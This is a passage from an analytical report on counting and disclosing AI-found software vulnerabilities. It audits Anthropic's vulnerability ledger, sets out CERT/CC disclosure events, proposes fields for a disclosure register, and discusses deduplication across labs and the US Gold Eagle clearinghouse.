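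Garrity also identified 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He suspects that maintainers or other researchers found these flaws independently while Anthropic's reports were pending. That would be further evidence of rediscovery, though a routine code change can also remove a flaw by accident. Because the patches came before the reports, these 18 belong in the ledger's count of fixed findings but not in the dashboard's count of patches.

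The lists of identifiers did not match either. In September, Anthropic's separate lists had 70 CVE records and 49 GitHub advisories, while its main ledger had 82 and 77. Anthropic holds an identifier back until the disclosure window has closed and the issuing organisation has published the record. This explains why some identifiers are missing altogether, but not why one public list was longer than another.

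Bulk updates also make the reveal dates unreliable, as in the OpenSSL case. An outsider who relied on those dates could conclude that Anthropic had published a finding on time when it had not.

### Corrections on both sides

Anthropic has fixed several of these faults. By November, its dashboard listed the FreeBSD flaw and gave the CVE number for the Ghost flaw. Anthropic had also added a change log, where it explains, for instance, that some dates moved by a day when it switched from Pacific Time to UTC.

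In November, according to the change log, Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and withdrawn findings. This lowered its totals for all reports, reports it had sent directly and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. Publicly correcting a total downwards is a good sign, but outsiders could hardly have caught the error themselves, because two sealed records of the same flaw have unrelated hashes.

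In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck was wrong to cite the jump in duplicates as proof of its earlier warning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The 419 withdrawals can't all be counted as errors or rediscoveries, because that label also covers edited records.

VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", although most are sealed. Subtracting duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 entries, which Poireault describes as validated, but outside firms have not reviewed many of them. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

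A few small discrepancies remain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,087 ledger entries with the status "disclosed", while VulnCheck counts 4,866 and attributes the difference to a bug in the ledger's filter. The larger number equals the dashboard's total of reports, so the filter probably also includes fixed findings, which would account for all but four of the 221 extra entries. VulnCheck gives 1,654 duplicates in its text but 1,670 in its table. The Ghost finding's identifier has changed since June, perhaps because Anthropic had two records of the same flaw and dropped the one it was using then.

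### Is a finding real, and is it a vulnerability?

Anthropic's main evidence of accuracy is that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. These firms have reviewed about 17% of all candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look serious, so the rate may be quite different for the rest.

Anthropic has estimated how many of Claude's findings are serious vulnerabilities by extrapolating from the ones that were reviewed. As of May, Claude had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these, according to Anthropic. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and high or critical in severity. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and concluded that it was on track for nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The estimate is sound only if the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones.

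Garrity doubts the 94.2% confirmation rate because Anthropic has marked so many findings as duplicates. Duplicates inflate the number of confirmed findings but have little effect on the rate. Even if all 1,654 duplicates were among the 6,009 confirmed findings, the firms would have confirmed 4,355 of the remaining 4,722, or 92.2%. The number of distinct confirmed flaws would then be more than a quarter lower than 6,009.

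The number of rejected findings fell between August and November, which new reviews alone cannot explain. EconoTimes reports that by 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings, confirming 4,576 and rejecting 432. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, which leaves 367 rejections. Anthropic must therefore have reclassified or stopped counting at least 65 rejected findings. Even if the firms had confirmed all 1,368 additional findings, the confirmation rate would have risen from 91.4% to only 93.2%, below the 94.2% that the November totals give. If Anthropic withdrew findings because a firm had rejected them, and then left them out of the count, the rate would rise without Claude becoming more accurate. The change log does not mention the number of rejections.

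The best evidence from a maintainer is *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), which describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms.

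Five findings are too few to support a general rate, but on 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl a larger batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. VulnCheck cited an interim count, in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34, as another reason to doubt the 94.2%. Stenberg later gave a fuller count in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers had accepted five reports as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

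The same batch can therefore look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the question.

| Findings | Who judged them | Share accepted | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,376 from many projects | Outside security firms | 94.2% | A real flaw, even if already known or unlikely to be fixed |
| 5 in curl, May | curl's security team | 20% | A vulnerability by curl's rules |
| 45 in curl, November | curl's maintainers | 11% | A vulnerability by curl's rules, which had become stricter |
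| The same 45 | curl's maintainers | 91% | Any real problem in the code |

The outside firms' standard is somewhere between curl's two standards, and many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might have met it. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it labelled bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

Neither batch directly tests the 94.2% figure, because OSS Scanner sends its reports without human review and Stenberg does not mention an outside firm checking the May findings. Curl is also an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before the first Mythos scan, so the easier flaws were gone. Maintainers of a less carefully examined project would probably have accepted a larger share of the reports.

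An accurate report can still take maintainers a lot of time for little gain in security. Stenberg's team found that 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. Because the flaws were so minor, he suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were similar.

### How serious are the flaws?

The published severity figures seem to contradict each other. According to Anthropic's November dashboard, Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. In Garrity's September audit of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have downgraded at least 40% of these findings to below high.

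Both results can be true because they cover different findings, assessed by different people. The dashboard's comparison covers ledger entries that a firm has reviewed, many of them still sealed. Garrity could use only entries with a maintainer's rating, which usually comes from a published advisory. Claude also rated a larger share of Garrity's group high or critical than of the dashboard's group, where the share was 77%.

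Maintainers also apply their own projects' rules, which Claude may not know. Anthropic acknowledges that one maintainer may rate a flaw as low when another would rate it as critical. It says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account. Maintainers' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since some maintainers may understate a flaw to avoid alarming users or, from 2027, to get a longer disclosure window.

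The 88.0% looks less impressive because both Claude and the firms rate most findings high. Two assessors who assigned the same mix of ratings at random would still agree 46% of the time. Agreement was weakest on the findings that Claude called critical, where a mistake would waste the most effort. The firms agreed with 170 of those 302 ratings, or 56%. When the two sides disagreed, Claude had given the higher rating three times out of four.

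The choice of findings probably raises the agreement too. Of the real findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the reviewers kept 69% at those levels in May. The share was 96% in the November comparison. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the comparison includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic puts serious ones first. A finding that a firm has downgraded to low may stay out of the ledger and never enter the comparison. The 1,868 findings are less than a third of those the firms have confirmed.

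Garrity has asked Anthropic to publish the CVSS details behind each rating. Readers could then see whether Claude's rating differed from a maintainer's over the damage an attack could do or over how easily an attacker could reach the faulty code.

### What independent counts add

Researchers can also look for AI's effect in the CVE list as a whole, without relying on a lab's dashboard. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and the Linux project. It chose well-known organisations to keep out poor-quality submissions. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

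In the August interview, Garrity gave an increase of about 45% for the first half of the year, much smaller than Epoch AI's figure. The two figures are compatible because Garrity counted entries of every severity from all sources over six months, while Epoch AI compared a single month with an earlier record. Both suggest that people are finding more flaws, but they don't show how many an AI found. Epoch AI also warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

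Anthropic's credited findings are too few to explain the overall rise in CVE records. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total at that point, and knew of attacks that used two of those flaws. The count is probably too low, like any count based on credits, and it leaves out flaws that other people found with Anthropic's models.

VulnCheck's count also covers different work from the dashboard. Anthropic counts 230 CVE records for the findings in its ledger, so at least 212 of VulnCheck's 442 must come from outside it. The November dashboard shows 11 of the 40 records in VulnCheck's April list. It omits all 28 for Firefox, which Anthropic probably reported outside this programme. It also omits the one for OpenSSL, which AISLE had reported first. VulnCheck's larger total therefore does not prove that Anthropic's ledger is missing hundreds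 of entries.

Outsiders also cannot yet confirm Anthropic's count of identifiers. Of the 733 it reports, the dashboard lists 95 CVE records and 63 GitHub advisories. Anyone can compare those 158, or 22%, with what the maintainers published, but the rest are still hidden. The shorter windows Anthropic announced in November should reduce the wait for reports sent from January 2027, if it also updates the ledger promptly.

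Some of Glasswing's results will never appear in the ledger, which covers open-source software. Cornelißen notes that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Outsiders can count those only if the partners publish advisories that mention Anthropic's model.

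## Which fields a register should hold and when to publish each

Outsiders have trouble checking Anthropic's totals partly because the ledger leaves out basic facts, such as the report date of a sealed finding. A register that published everything about a flaw on day 0 would be easy to check, but attackers could use the details to exploit the flaw. A register's designers therefore have to decide which facts to record and when to publish each. A sensible first step is to list the events worth recording, which CERT/CC has already done.

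### Six events and the order they should come in

CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* uses a model of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) that Householder and Spring published in 2021. The model has six events:

- Vendor aware: the vendor or maintainer learns of the flaw.
- Fix ready: the vendor has a fix that users could install.
- Fix deployed: users have installed it.
- Public aware: the public learns of the flaw.
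- Exploit public: somebody publishes a method of attack in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- Attacks observed: there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw.

CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* tracks whether each of six events has happened to a vulnerability. Three can happen only in order, since the vendor must learn of the flaw before a fix is ready, and the fix must be ready before it is deployed. This gives four possible stages, including the one before the vendor knows. The other three events are the public learning of the flaw, an exploit being published and attacks being observed. Each has either happened or not, which gives eight combinations, so the model has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

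The order of disclosure matters because it determines who can act first. If an exploit comes out before the fix, even attackers who couldn't have written one can use it. If the public hears before the vendor does, the vendor has to answer worried customers while it is still looking for the fault. CERT/CC lists 12 preferences about this order, each of the form "fix ready before exploit public", and ranks them roughly by how desirable they are.

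The picture-library flaw does well by this standard. The maintainers learned of it on day 0 and released a fix on day 30, when the public also found out. One phone owner installed the update on day 75, and the finder published a sample file on day 90. If an attack that never happens counts as the last event, that owner's case meets 11 of the 12 preferences. The case of an owner who updates on day 100 meets only 10, because the sample file was published before the owner installed the update.

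Neither case meets the first preference on the list, that a fix be deployed before the public is aware of the vulnerability. Most software doesn't meet it either, because people who install their own updates have to hear about an update before they can install it. CERT/CC calls deployment without the user's help "a rare engineering feat".

The model is less useful for deciding how much to publish, because it treats public awareness as all or nothing. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD*, which extends the model to flaws that affect several vendors, counts even limited information as public awareness. By that standard, a Project Zero notice violates the second preference, that a fix be ready before the public is aware, just as a full technical report would. A hash commitment probably does not, because it doesn't reveal which software has the flaw. A register therefore has to divide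 public awareness into separate facts and give each its own date.

### Events that current registers leave out

Project Zero's page shows when the vendor learned of a flaw. Anthropic shows that date only on the finding card, after the disclosure window closes. Neither register has a field for the day an exploit became public or the day somebody first saw an attack. CISA's catalogue covers attacks, but only on flaws that already have a CVE number.

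Both registers record when a fix was released, which can be long after it was ready. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates the two dates because a vendor can have a fix that users do not know about yet. In the browsers that Schoen studied, a fix typically sat in the public code for more than a month before it was released. With both dates, a reader could tell whether a vendor is slow to write fixes or slow to release them.

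Deployment is the hardest event to record because it happens separately on every device. CERT/CC concedes that its model simplifies this by treating deployment as a single moment. It also recommends tracking the events before deployment separately for each affected product. On day 30 the picture library has a fix, but the phone maker has only just heard of the flaw. A register with one status per flaw would show "fixed" and hide the phone maker's delay.

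Separate tracks also make it harder to decide when to publish. Suppose only four of five vendors have a fix. CERT/CC thinks coordinators usually publish when most vendors are ready, while considering how many users the last vendor has and how much danger those users would face. A register can show afterwards which vendors were not ready, but it cannot settle when to publish.

### The fields

The table lists what a register should hold. An asterisk marks the fields whose timing depends on the reader's view of early notice.

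| Field | Question it answers | Earliest stage | Risk of publishing it then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which finding is this? | Sealing | Almost none, if it is random and not part of the sealed text |
| Hash commitment | Did the lab have this text? | Sealing | Attackers can test guesses, unless the text contains a salt |
| Outside timestamp | Could the lab have backdated the hash? | Sealing | Entries sealed together may turn out to concern one project |
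| Model used* | Which AI found the flaw? | Report | With a product's name, tells attackers which tool to try |
| Human review* | Who has checked that the flaw is real? | Report | With a product's name, tells attackers that a search is worthwhile |
| Report date | How long has the maintainer known? | Report | Very little |
| Deadline and extensions | When will details come out, and has the date moved? | Report | With a product's name, shows attackers how long they may have |
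| Status and dated history | What has happened so far? | Report | "Fix ready" tells attackers to watch the code, so that step should stay private until the release |
| Severity, scoring vector and assessor* | How bad is it, who says so, and why? | Report for the rating, fix for the vector | With a product's name, helps attackers choose a target |
| Product* | Who should prepare? | About a week after the report | Tells attackers where to search |
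| Type of flaw | What mistake should other developers look for? | Fix | Saves attackers some work in studying the fix |
| Fixed version | What should users install? | Fix | Attackers can compare the old and new code |
| Advisory links | What does the maintainer say? | Advisory | None beyond the advisory itself |
| First protected users, by product | When did the fix reach people? | First update | Shows which products still lack the fix |
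| Public exploit and known attacks | How urgent is it? | As soon as someone confirms them | May attract more attackers |
| Duplicates | Has someone already counted this flaw? | When the keeper notices | A link between entries can give away a sealed one |
| Reason for withdrawal | Was the finding wrong? | Withdrawal | Almost none, if the keeper picks from a short list |

When to publish the four fields marked with asterisks depends on whether the register names the product before the fix comes out. If it keeps the product secret until then, it can publish the model, the review and the severity on the day of the report, because they are nearly useless to an attacker who doesn't know the product. If it names the product early, it should hold the other three back until the fix comes out, because each would help an attacker decide whether to search that product. A reader who thinks the public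 needs nothing before a fix could argue for holding back all four, but outsiders would then have no way to count the serious flaws still waiting to be fixed.

Every change of status needs two dates, one for when the event happened and one for when the register first showed it. A second date would have exposed the unreliable reveal dates that Garrity found in Anthropic's ledger. A register should also distinguish "not yet" from "unknown". On Project Zero's page, "Unknown" can mean either that no phone has the fix or that nobody has checked.

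A field for the model that found each flaw would be easy to add. Anthropic already labels reports to maintainers when an AI found the flaw, but its sealed files lack this field, and the dashboard combines findings from Claude Mythos Preview with those from other Claude models. If each entry gave the exact model, researchers could compare how often other people rediscover the flaws each model finds.

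A scoring vector is a line of codes that shows how an assessor reached a CVSS score, which is the detail Garrity wants Anthropic to publish. For the picture flaw, the phone maker's vector would include AV:N, which means the attack comes over a network, and UI:N, which means the victim need not do anything. The other codes would show that the attack is easy to carry out, needs no account and gives the attacker full control of the app. Together they give a score of 9.8. The library's maintainers, who assume the user has to open the picture, would write UI:R and get 8.8. A reader can see from the vectors that the two sides disagree about a single fact, but might think one side was exaggerating if given only the scores. Ratings can also change, and Anthropic (2026) handles this well by showing a firm's revised rating beside the one in the sealed file.

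One flaw can have several advisories, and one advisory can cover several flaws. On Anthropic's November dashboard, four findings have two CVE numbers each. Three GitHub advisories for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, each list the same three findings. That makes nine links for three flaws, and the list does not show which advisory describes which flaw. The keeper should match each advisory to the right findings and count findings rather than links.

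Anthropic's "withdrawn" label covers both mistakes and edits, so a register should give a reason whenever it drops an entry. Four reasons would cover most cases: "duplicates another of our entries", "already known", "not a flaw" and "replaced by a corrected entry". For a replaced entry, the register could also link the old hash to the new one, since both hashes are the lab's own and neither reveals the product.

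### One finding at five stages

Suppose a lab seals the picture-library flaw on 25 February and reports it on 1 March, with a 90-day disclosure window. The record grows as follows, and nothing is removed from it.

| Stage | What the public record gains |
|---|---|
| 1. Sealed, 25 February | Identifier: R-4K7Q. Hash: all 128 digits. Outside timestamp: 25 February. Status: not yet reported. |
| 2. Reported, 1 March | Status: reported 1 March. Deadline: 30 May. Extensions: none. **If the register names products early:** product, from 8 March: piclib. **If it does not:** severity: high (lab). Review: outside firm. Model: exact name and version. |
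| 3. Fix released, 31 March | Product: piclib, versions 2.0 to 2.4. Fixed version: 2.5. Fix ready: 24 March. Type of flaw: integer overflow. Severity: 8.8 (maintainers), with vector. CVE and GitHub advisory links. Also the lab's rating, review and model, if not yet public. |
| 4. Phone update released, 30 April | Second product: the phone maker's messaging app. Fix released: 30 April. First protected device: 30 April. Severity: 9.8 (phone maker), with vector. |
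| 5. Details published, 30 May | The sealed file with its salt. Location: line 212. Steps to reproduce the flaw and a sample file. Public exploit: 30 May. Known attacks: none. |

The two versions of the record differ only between 1 and 31 March. With early notice, the phone maker learns the product's name on 8 March and has 23 days to reserve engineers before the fix arrives, but an attacker has the same 23 days to search one small library for the flaw. Without early notice, neither learns anything useful, but an outsider can see that a serious report has been waiting since 1 March.

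The versions are identical from stage 3 onward. The register's keeper adds the messaging app only at stage 4, because the keeper may not know before then that the app contains the library. CERT/CC describes this as an unsolved problem and sees promise in the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. The finished record still omits the owner who installed the update on 15 May. To record installations, the phone maker would have to publish how many of its phones had the update by certain dates.

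If the maintainers never answered, the record would go straight from stage 2 to stage 5, and on 30 May it would name the library and show 90 days without a fix. If they showed on 12 March that the report was wrong, the record would read "withdrawn 12 March: not a flaw", and a register that had not yet named piclib would never have to. If the register had already named it, the correction should stay next to the name, because copies of the notice will still be circulating.

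### When two labs find the same flaw

This design works for one lab, but several labs now search the same software. Suppose a second lab finds the picture flaw and gives its location as line 214, where the program crashes, instead of line 212, where the multiplication goes wrong. Its hash would be completely different from the first lab's. Even identical descriptions would produce different hashes if each lab added its own salt. The public would see two sealed entries and count the same flaw twice.

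The error could be large. Bagnall guessed that Samba receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. If each of those bugs is reported exactly twice, 100 bugs produce 133 reports, and adding up the finders' totals overstates the number of bugs by a third. Unlike Samba's developers, readers of two sealed ledgers cannot see which reports are repeats.

The labs could try to make their hashes match by fingerprinting only a few standard facts, such as the project, the line and the type of flaw. They would still have to record these facts identically, which is difficult. For example, one FreeRDP title on Anthropic's dashboard places the flaw in "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc", a file that belongs to a tool for detecting memory errors, not to FreeRDP.

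Matching fingerprints would also make findings harder to keep secret. Two labs can get the same hash only if they hash the same text, so neither can add a salt of its own. A library of 50,000 lines with 20 possible types of flaw has only a million possible fingerprints, and an attacker who can compute a billion hashes a second could try them all in a thousandth of a second. The labs could mix in a shared secret key, but then any lab could test guesses about the others' findings, and a leak of the key would expose every fingerprint.

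A simpler remedy is to wait until the maintainers publish an advisory with a CVE number. Both labs can then add the number to their entries, and readers can merge the two. This needs no new institution and reveals nothing early, but the totals count the flaw twice until it is fixed.

The CVE Program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reports. This could make matching records harder. If both labs can number flaws in the same product, one flaw may get two numbers unless they check with each other or with the maintainer first.

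The most complete remedy is a shared coordinator that receives every lab's reports in confidence, decides which describe the same flaw and gives each flaw one case number. This is manageable because the coordinator would only have to compare reports about the same project. Anthropic had about seven reports per project in November. If a second lab sent as many reports to the same projects, with the reports spread evenly across them, the coordinator would have about 38,000 pairs to compare. A language model could do most of the sorting, and people could check the doubtful cases.

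A coordinator could also measure rediscovery, which is how often different finders report the same flaw. The debate over disclosure windows lacks this figure. A second report of a flaw is a sign that attackers may be able to find it too, so the coordinator could ask the maintainer to treat it as urgent. The overlap between finders' lists also gives a rough idea of how many flaws are still unfound. Suppose one lab finds 60 flaws in a project, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second lab found a third of the first lab's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the project, there are about 120, of which the labs have found 80. The true total is probably higher, because AI systems tend to miss the same flaws.

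The main drawback is a single collection of unfixed flaws, which spies and criminals would badly want. The PHP case shows how hard it is to keep even two flaws secret among many parties. A coordinator also needs skilled staff, and competing labs would have to trust it with their results. The coordinator could hold only the project, location and type of each flaw, and leave working demonstrations with the labs. A thief would then have to work out how to exploit each flaw, but would still know where to look.

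### The US clearinghouse

The US government has started to build something close to such a coordinator. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those found, and decide which fixes come first.

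According to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*, the government developed a central intake system for AI-found flaws with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. The White House (2026) launched the system in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it was already receiving reports.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury. At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. Experts interviewed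 in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they saw some use in Gold Eagle for deciding what to patch first.

Gold Eagle could reduce double counting by merging reports of the same flaw, as any shared coordinator could, or by stopping labs from searching the same code. The order calls the second "deconflicting" scans, and the White House lists less duplicate scanning among the project's aims. Avoiding duplicate scans would save money and spare maintainers some repeated reports. But different tools find partly different flaws, as Project Zero's comparison of Big Sleep with a fuzzer showed. If Gold Eagle assigned each project to a single lab, it would leave flaws that another lab's tools could have found, and attackers could still search for them with other tools.

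Trust may be a larger obstacle. The order gives a role to the National Security Agency, which protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and an unfixed flaw is useful for both jobs. The order sets no limits on what agencies may do with the flaws they learn about through the clearinghouse. Maintainers outside the United States may therefore want labs to send reports elsewhere. Since participation is voluntary, a total from Gold Eagle would cover only what the labs choose to send.

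More coordination will not help if the clearinghouse forwards every report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now struggle with large numbers of genuine findings as well as worthless ones. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the clearinghouse should judge reports by shared standards and forward only those that are credible, exploitable and important for critical infrastructure. Otherwise, it warns, the result is "just automating bigger backlogs". It also recommends working with NIST on guidelines to help open-source maintainers review and release patches faster.

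The CVE Program could host a shared register instead. It already has members in many countries and a common set of identifiers. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on AI-found flaws, according to its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). But the CVE list records published flaws, so the Program would need a new, confidential system to match sealed entries.

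The White House announcement does not mention a public list of what Gold Eagle receives. Publishing individual entries would raise the dispute over early notice again. Gold Eagle could avoid this by publishing monthly totals of reports received, distinct flaws described, and flaws found by more than one lab, along with how long the oldest flaw had gone without a fix. Outsiders would then have figures that no single lab controls, and attackers would learn very little from them.
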